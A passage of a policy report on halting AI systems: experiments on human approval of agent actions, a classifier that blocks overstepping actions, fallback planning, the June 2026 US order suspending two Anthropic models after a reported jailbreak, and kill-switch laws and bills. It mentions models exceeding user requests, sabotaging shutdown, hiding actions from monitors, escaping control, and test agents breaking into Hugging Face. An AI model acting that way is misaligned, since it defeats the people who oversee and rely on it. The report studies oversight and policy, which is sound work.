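A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a task with failed checks, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. With one correct task in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

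Yan's experiment comes closer to the decision to halt an agent in the middle of its work than finding an error in code does. In it, 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. For another, a model reviewed the actions. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

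The standing rules protected people least. They blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than approval of every action did (95% confidence interval 8 to 32), and 14.5 points less than the reviewing model did. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. In that group, 148 overreaching actions went through, about 60% of the total, and a person had approved 133 of them. People may be more careful with their own money than in a simulation, but they would also be busier.

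Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, but Anthropic also reports that people stop paying close attention. Its alternative is a classifier that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. In tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. Anthropic collected those 52 from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any overstep that nobody noticed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the model and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, it ends the process.

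Users appear to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often. Blockchain News reports that new users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in 9%, while the share of sessions with fully automatic approval rose from roughly 20% to over 40%. These interruption rates don't show whether users interrupted in time.

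Some evidence favours human involvement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems in which agents that a person could steer performed better than fully autonomous ones, and it adds that people supply context the agent lacks. However, better results on ordinary tasks do not show that people catch the rare dangerous action, and little research addresses that question. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on oversight is either conceptual or confined to artificial checking tasks. Both experiments above used such tasks.

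*Regulating AI Agents* questions whether people can override agents in real time when many agents interact at superhuman speed, and notes that close supervision removes much of the reason for using an agent. It therefore makes sense to require human approval only before actions that nobody can undo, and to let software enforce limits on the rest.

### Preparing to lose the service

Users also face disruption when somebody else stops the system. An organisation can reduce that disruption only if it knows where it depends on a model. Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper Security, advised ITPro's readers to list the models behind their important processes, along with the suppliers and data each one needs. Compiling this list can be difficult. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava says that large companies don't always know when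 a vendor has turned on AI features in software they already use.

The next step is to set up a fallback model. Gartner's *First Take* warns that an agent wired directly to one vendor's API breaks as soon as the vendor withdraws the model. It recommends putting a proxy between the two, so the organisation can redirect requests to another vendor or to an open model on its own servers. The reasoning is sound, though Gartner sells advice on such projects. The fallback needs testing in advance on real work, because a prompt that suits one model may produce poor results from another.

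An organisation should therefore keep prompts, templates and examples of corrected output in its own files, where a vendor's shutdown cannot affect them. It usually cannot move a fine-tuned model off the vendor's servers, but it can move the examples used to train it. Staff also need a manual procedure that they have practised recently, in case the fallback fails as well.

A vendor can promise by contract to give months of warning before it retires a model, but no contract can guarantee warning of an emergency order. An Axios headline that Perez cites put Anthropic's own deadline in June at 90 minutes. A customer can still require the vendor to pass on any order at once, give the reason if the law allows, keep stored data available for export and refund fees for the lost service. Bhargava reports that some companies already ask vendors for ways to stop an AI product, because they cannot intervene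 in a hosted system themselves.

### A hospital office with two hours' notice

Suppose five clerks in a hospital office use an AI assistant to draft letters to patients' family doctors. The office has 40 new letters to write each hour, and a clerk needs six minutes to check a draft, so the five can check 50 an hour. At 10 a.m. the vendor announces that the model will stop working at noon. An assistant that only drafts letters for clerks to check is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so the hospital can choose whether and how to prepare for losing it.

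The office manager first confirms with the vendor's named contact that the message is genuine. One clerk exports the drafts that exist only in the vendor's service. The others use the remaining time for letters that report a change of medicine or ask the family doctor to act within days. The IT department checks that the hospital has a contract with the fallback vendor that covers patient records. If it doesn't, two hours will not be enough to get one signed.

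At noon the clerks begin writing by hand, at 20 minutes a letter. Together they finish 15 an hour, or 75 by five o'clock, while 200 arrive. If 60 of those are urgent, all 60 still go out that day, but 125 other letters wait. The next morning the office switches to a fallback model that it tested in the spring. Checking takes longer, at 7½ minutes a letter, so the clerks can handle 40 an hour. They keep up with new letters but can't clear the backlog without overtime or extra staff.

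Without a fallback, the office would fall another 25 letters behind every hour. Within days, the delay of even a routine letter could put a patient at risk, for example if the letter told a doctor to repeat a blood test. The manual procedure protects patients for an afternoon, but a longer outage requires the tested fallback.

### When a fallback keeps the danger going

A good fallback can also defeat the purpose of a stop. Suppose the hospital had instead let an agent send the letters itself, and the agent began sending them to the wrong patients. If the vendor withdrew the model in response, the proxy would pass the next request to another model within seconds. That model would use the same harness, address list and credentials, so letters might keep going to the wrong patients.

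Whether switching models is safe depends on the source of the danger. In June, the US government said it was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the hospital could have drafted letters with a different model without prolonging that danger. If the problem is the agent's task or permissions, it will remain after the model is replaced. A fallback can also add a risk, because an open model on the hospital's own servers comes without the developer's external classifiers.

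An automatic proxy cannot tell these cases apart. The hospital could let it switch models only for work that a person checks before it leaves the hospital. Agents that send, pay or delete would stay off until a named employee had found out why the model was withdrawn and tested the replacement. If the vendor could not give a reason, the office could continue with drafts alone. This would delay some harmless work, but far less than shutting down the whole office.

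The same proxy can block every model at once, so the hospital can stop them itself. Many organisations have not prepared a way to do this. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products and so has an interest in the result. But an organisation that has rehearsed only how to keep working by switching vendors will be badly prepared to stop its AI systems.

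## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone. Other Claude models kept working. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

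| Date | Decision | Who could then use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: selected partners, for cyber defence |
| 12 June | Lutnick requires licences; Anthropic disables both models | No customers |
| 26 June | Lutnick drops the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff | Mythos 5: approved US organisations, as Anthropic reconnects them. Fable 5: no customers |
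| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models | No immediate change |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide | Fable 5: the public, with other companies' clouds to follow. Mythos 5: approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were on the approved list for Mythos 5. Fable 5 was offline for more than two and a half weeks after three days on the market.

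### Amazon's warning and the two accounts

Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and rents it computing power, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to express concern that both models could be jailbroken, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon declined to detail its talks with the government. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* adds that executives at other technology companies gave similar warnings.

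Heim and colleagues had feared that a compute provider with a stake in a developer would help it hide problems from the government. Amazon reportedly did the opposite. It could also have withdrawn Fable 5 from its own cloud, but customers could still have used the model through Google, Microsoft or Anthropic itself, whereas the government could stop all of these companies from offering it.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national-security threat. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that the government had given no earlier sign of such a concern.

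David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, gave the government's account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that a trusted partner had reported the bypass, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly". He described the consequences of the bypass in terms of a cyber weapon.

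Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow bypass that had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. The company had received only verbal evidence from the government. The statement did not mention that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 June. By then it had given the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws, and every model it tried, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the government has published nothing that contradicts them.

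The two accounts are partly compatible, although Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that they cannot both be true. The bypass may have been minor, and Anthropic may also have refused to withdraw the model. Bove cites a report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw it. The accounts conflict over how serious the bypass was and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to repair it. During the two and a half weeks of negotiations, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the method, so a repair within 90 minutes was probably never possible.

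The bypass also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners who were supposed to have its hacking abilities. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's letter instead cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Duncan's *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (2026) reports that the administration had already considered export controls some weeks earlier, when Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, but held off after Anthropic revoked the access. Officials were therefore worried about foreign users before Amazon's warning.

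In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said such assessments were the job of another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the safeguards Fable 5 had when Lutnick stopped it and the new ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

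### The terms for lifting the controls

In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex and for their foreign employees. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

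On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In a letter to Anthropic that day, he wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman's Reuters report on the letter, Commerce could require licences again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

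Anthropic published a longer list of its own commitments:

- Government testers will get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- The company will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and competitors on a voluntary security standard.

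The main technical change was the new classifier, which blocks the reported method but also causes more false alarms. Anthropic also began setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock.

Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others could learn the method. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure, according to Anthropic's evidence. Such a scale could give a government a clearer threshold for ordering a stop, although developers would have an interest in setting it high.

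### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The order depended on export law, which works in the following steps:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. BIS does this through the Export Administration Regulations.
2. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation.
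3. An export usually means sending something abroad. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.
4. A company that exports without a required licence risks civil and criminal penalties, which Lutnick's letter threatened.

The order covers ordinary users only if answering a prompt counts as exporting or releasing the model, which is the most disputed step in the argument.

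BIS had used "is informed" letters before, mainly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Kessler told Congress that the letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Skipping that review makes the letters quick to issue but removes a check on mistaken orders.

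Lutnick cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. If Commerce defended that scope by arguing that a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian customer, the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service.

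The government did not publish the letter, so legal commentators at first had to work without it, and Just Security described it as undisclosed. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes from a copy. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, states that Bloomberg published the letter itself on 16 June. This appears correct, since Duncan's article of 18 June also mentions a copy published by Bloomberg.

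Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, analysed the order on 15 June, before the text was public. The essay could examine the actual wording:

| What Commerce might be controlling | Rozenshtein | Harvard Law Review essay |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The clearest fit, but ordinary users never receive them; the control would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff | Access to weights is probably a release |
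| The model's answers | Arguably technology, if someone needs them to develop or use a controlled item | The letter names the models, not their answers, and identifies no such items |
| Use of the hosted model | Far from clear that this is an export | Probably not a release, because users never see the weights or source code |

Both writers doubt that using a hosted model is an export. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework plausible at first sight. He thinks a ban on all foreign access would have to be justified as preventive, on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers. That justification depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

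The government's best argument may be that access gradually gives away the technology, because competitors can use distillation to copy a model from its answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from a finished program, which engineers can sometimes do, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. The comparison is persuasive because distillation is also laborious and does not reveal the original weights.

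Mayer Brown's evidence also supports the essay. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June. The House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce power over remote use, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought Commerce lacked that power.

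Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June because some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It asked the court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under export law and that the models were informational materials, which a separate law on emergency economic powers protects.

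The court never decided these questions. Legion sued 11 days after the order, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Anthropic was not a party to the case. Without a ruling, Commerce can use the same legal theory again, and another short stop may also end before a judge can rule on it.

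### An order about people, enforced at the API

Lutnick's order depended on who a user was, but Anthropic had to enforce it at the API, which identifies accounts. Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples is an American company, and four of its employees use Fable 5 through the claims assistant: an American in Ohio, a German with permanent residence in the United States, an Indian programmer in Ohio on a temporary work visa, and an American visiting Paris.

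If using the model counts as an export, the first two employees need no licence, because export law treats permanent residents like citizens. The insurer's programmer needs one even though she has not left Ohio. The visitor to Paris may also need one, because the order covered exports to any destination abroad. Anthropic receives all four employees' requests from the same program with the same key.

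The insurer could use its personnel records to sort these employees, but the order went to Anthropic. To keep the American users connected, Anthropic would have had to ask every business customer, on a Friday evening, to check its staff. It also had individual subscribers, who had no employer to check them. The R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that registration does not ask for nationality.

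The institute concludes that compliance was "completely impossible" without a shutdown. That was true on the night, but less so over several weeks. Anthropic could have reopened the models to companies that promised to give access only to citizens and permanent residents, and it could have asked individual subscribers for identity documents. Users would have given up some privacy, and an American could still have passed answers to a foreign colleague.

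On 26 June, Commerce took a simpler approach and approved whole organisations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic could enforce that decision with its existing controls because it only had to identify which accounts belonged to the approved organisations. If Lutnick had written the first order the same way, Anthropic could have kept some American defenders connected throughout, but he would have needed time to decide which ones to trust before issuing it.

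The order also applied to Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic knew their nationalities, so it could easily sort them. However, Rozenshtein warned that excluding foreign researchers could remove some of the people needed to fix the safeguards. Commerce let them use Mythos 5 again after two weeks. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted until 30 June.

### What the stop achieved and what it cost

Stopping a model while experts examine a new bypass can be reasonable, because nobody knows at first whether a narrow method will lead to a broader one. The shutdown also gave Anthropic a strong reason to build the new classifier and promise the government earlier access, though it might have done both without a worldwide shutdown. The case for keeping Fable 5 offline weakened once tests showed that other models could do the same things.

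An attacker who wanted the abilities described in Amazon's report could have used Opus 4.8, which Anthropic never took offline. Krikorian notes that Chinese developers also released two capable open-weight models around the time of the ban. He cites a UK test in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, and Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. However, only selected partners had access to Mythos 5, so the shutdown mainly deprived defenders of its special abilities.

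More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the US government to lift the restrictions. The government was worried about weak safeguards, but its order also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models. The institute had come closer than Anthropic's other outside testers to a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

Krikorian also points to the software flaws that defenders were finding with Mythos Preview. His company fixed 271 of them in one release of Firefox. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had fixed 97, or about 6%. Most projects already had more reports than they could handle, so a few weeks' pause in finding new flaws probably did less damage than one would expect from the number reported. The loss was greater for teams that also used the models to write fixes.

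No one has published a reliable estimate of the harm to ordinary customers. Legion called its own harm "existential", which seems exaggerated, since the model had been on sale for three days and Anthropic's older models were still available. The wider damage may be to customers' trust. The R Street Institute expects foreign governments to develop their own AI or look for other suppliers, now that they know Washington can cut them off without explanation. It offers no evidence that any had done so because of the order, but a foreign hospital or bank would have good reason to arrange a fallback outside the United States.

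Some commentators suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes a security researcher who thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. The government imposed no similar controls on GPT-5.5, which supports the suspicion of unequal treatment. But on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure.

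That request was formally voluntary, and so was the pre-release model testing system the president had created by executive order on 2 June. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to take part. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

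## Laws and bills that let a government order a stop

When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it had to use export law because Congress had passed no statute for stopping AI systems. Congress still had not passed one by early December. The European Union, South Korea, Vietnam and China have laws that let an official order some kind of stop. Most of these laws apply to a product's availability or to a public service rather than to a running system.

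### Powers in force outside the United States

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can order the company behind a general-purpose model to offer it less widely, take it off the market or recall it. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez surveyed forty AI-governance instruments and found no binding provision other than Article 93 that applies to the model underlying finished products.

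The European Commission's power to make a provider withdraw a model, under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, has applied since August 2026. The Commission may use it where "necessary and appropriate", which does not require an incident or proof of harm. It can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Article 93 sets no conditions for bringing a withdrawn model back. The power covers only the EU market, so a developer could comply by blocking European customers while serving everyone else.

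National regulators deal with finished AI systems. If a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, the regulator gives the responsible company at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the company does not act, the regulator must restrict or ban the system. Article 82 also lets a regulator demand measures against a high-risk system that follows every rule but is still dangerous. A recall can include disabling a system that customers already use. Regulators will have fewer rules to enforce until the postponed duties for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027. No regulator may operate the stop button that Article 14 will require.

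Perez points out that the duty to act can fall on a company that cannot carry it out. Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples buys software that sets health-insurance premiums, which is a high-risk use, and offers it to brokers under its own name. The insurer then becomes the system's provider and must answer the regulator's order, even though the vendor may still run the software on its own servers. The vendor owes the insurer information and reasonable technical access, but under the Act that help is meant for showing that the system meets the rules. The insurer would be wise to have the contract require the vendor to help with a shutdown.

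South Korea's law has the most direct wording. Article 60 of its 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency require a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to activate a function the company never built. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, with no institution set up to exercise it, would work in an emergency.

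A newer Korean law, the Framework Act on AI, took effect in January 2026. Under it, the science minister can order a company to stop or correct a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. It also funds research into how companies might implement the emergency shutdown that legislators provided for six years ago.

Perez considers Vietnam's division of responsibilities the most complete of any national law he examined. Since March 2026, developers and providers there have had to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. State agencies can require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment even if the company has not refused to act. Systems already running when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, but the state can request their suspension sooner if it finds they could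 cause serious harm.

China's stop powers mainly serve to control information. Under rules from 2023, regulators can suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. Rules on human-like AI services, in effect since July 2026, let regulators order a service to stop if its provider refuses to make corrections. A provider that discovers a major security threat must itself limit or stop the service and keep the records.

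### What US law provides

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, does not authorise anyone to stop a model. It directs officials to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. A clause in the same section rules out reading it as authority for compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

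The order divides AI security work among five officials and names no lead. Perez writes that none of the five was involved in the June stop. That is doubtful, because Amazon's chief executive took his warning to one of them, Treasury Secretary Bessent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed in September, is voluntary. It recommends internal controls and outside audits but does not mention halting a system.

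State laws mostly require reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, make developers report critical safety incidents. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If an incident puts people at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives the authority receiving the report power to stop the model or ensures that the authority has staff who understand the report.

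California's AI Transparency Act comes closer to a stop order. If a customer alters a licensed system so that it can no longer label AI-generated content, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, and that customer must stop using the system, though it keeps running for everyone else. The state's attorney general can sue to enforce these requirements.

California's governor vetoed a much broader state bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down a training run, the model itself and every derivative under their control. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. In some circumstances, operators of computing clusters would have needed a shutdown capability too.

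### The AI Kill Switch Act

According to Perez, H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026.

The text published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu defines a system as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it runs such a system, or a product that contains one, and offers the technology to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. It must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt.

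The revenue test could exclude new models. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, the government could not have used the Act against Fable 5 before 2027. If it applies to all of a company's covered models together, Anthropic would probably have been covered from the first day. The broader reading fits the bill's purpose better, but the wording allows either.

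The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could settle this, because it would have to update both definitions within 90 days and every year afterwards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would also determine which incidents the law covers. The text does not give it that power. It fixes four kinds of incident, all of which have to occur outside testing:

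- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escapes control, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

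Only the clause on deaths and economic damage requires any harm, so a model that hid one trivial action from a monitor would qualify. The main protection against an excessive order would be the rule that the response must be proportionate. The list does not mention people getting past a model's safeguards. The bypass that Amazon reported in June would probably not have justified an order unless somebody had used it to cause deaths or damage on that scale.

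An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that an incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take proportionate action. This may mean suspending one account or pattern of use, ending users' access, stopping inference or shutting the system down.
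3. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable. It also preserves the weights and operating records, notifies users where it can, and confirms that it has complied.
4. CISA verifies this through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.
5. The Secretary reports the incident and the order to Congress.

Anadolu Agency notes that Homeland Security would have no direct access to the developer's servers. It would depend on the company to act, as the Commerce Department did in June. The bill also mentions milder measures, such as throttling, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the system. CISA would have to consider these when writing the rules on what companies must be able to do.

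A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. Only the company that received the order would have these rights, so a customer such as Legion, which sued over the June controls, could not use them.

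The bill has no procedure for ending a stop. An order does not expire, the Secretary does not have to review it periodically, and the bill sets no standard a company could meet to show that it had fixed the problem. If its appeals failed, the company would have to wait until the Secretary chose to lift the order.

A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the general duties and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. CISA would have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing either fine. A company that only just met the revenue test would take in about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the higher fine could ruin it. But a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in about $137 million a day, and could lose far more by obeying a full shutdown than by paying the fine. Against a company of that size, the Attorney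 General's power to ask a court to enforce the law would matter more.

By 5 October at least ten more members had cosponsored the bill, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. They included the Republican Anna Paulina Luna and Ami Bera, who had questioned Kessler about the June order. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, a member will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats will then hold majorities in both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

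### Would the Act have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would probably not have covered that attack, because the agents were taking part in a hacking test and the bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Anadolu Agency and Broadband Breakfast both doubt that the bill would have applied.

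Homeland Security could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents inside another company's servers have left that environment. This is a reasonable argument, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could answer that the test was still running. CISA could not remove the exemption by changing its rules, because the exemption is part of the list of incidents. The bill also may not cover both models. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems that a company offers to others, and by then GPT-5.6 Sol was available to customers but the research model was not.

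Even without the exemption, an order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because nobody traced the attack to OpenAI until a week after it ended. The bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, so OpenAI's report would have been due around 4 August, after the company had finished its own shutdown.

A quick order could still have helped, because OpenAI took until 29 July to find the last known version of the research model's family. Under the bill, CISA itself would have had to verify the shutdown, and its inspectors might have found that version sooner.

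### Would it cover an open-weight model?

Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computing power to train a model and publishes the weights, and the insurer runs a copy on its own machines. The insurer doesn't offer the model to anyone else, so the Act would not cover it, whatever the model did.

The developer would be covered only if it had earned $500 million from a model it gives away and if a download counted as a mechanism "similar" to an API or a hosted service. Both are unlikely. A cloud company that hosted the model and earned enough from it would be covered, and Homeland Security could order the company to stop. That would end the service for its customers, but the insurer's copy would keep running.

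When CISA updated the definitions, it would have to consider how developers release their weights, so it could extend the law to developers of open-weight models. That would not give those developers a way to stop copies of their models. An expert quoted by Computer Weekly similarly expects the bill to control providers but not criminals, who can run open or foreign copies.

### Other bills in Congress

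The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The Secretary could act before an incident happened, so the government might be able to halt a dangerous test before any agent escaped. But officials would need to know about the test, and somebody would have to judge how likely the catastrophe was.

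Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as Lieu's bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. Lau and colleagues report that by the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. Trahan's outline would keep state laws that protect people better, but she had not published a new text by 26 November.

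In the Senate, Republican John Kennedy has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in every advanced AI model sold in the United States, but the company would decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Lieu's House bill would also ensure that models can be stopped, but it would let the government order the stop. On 16 September Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance his bill, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul objected that such an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software.

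The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced in early September, would direct NIST to publish guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. Common Dreams describes the guidelines as voluntary. The bill would not let the government order a stop, but the guidelines could make it easier to identify an agent and revoke its access.

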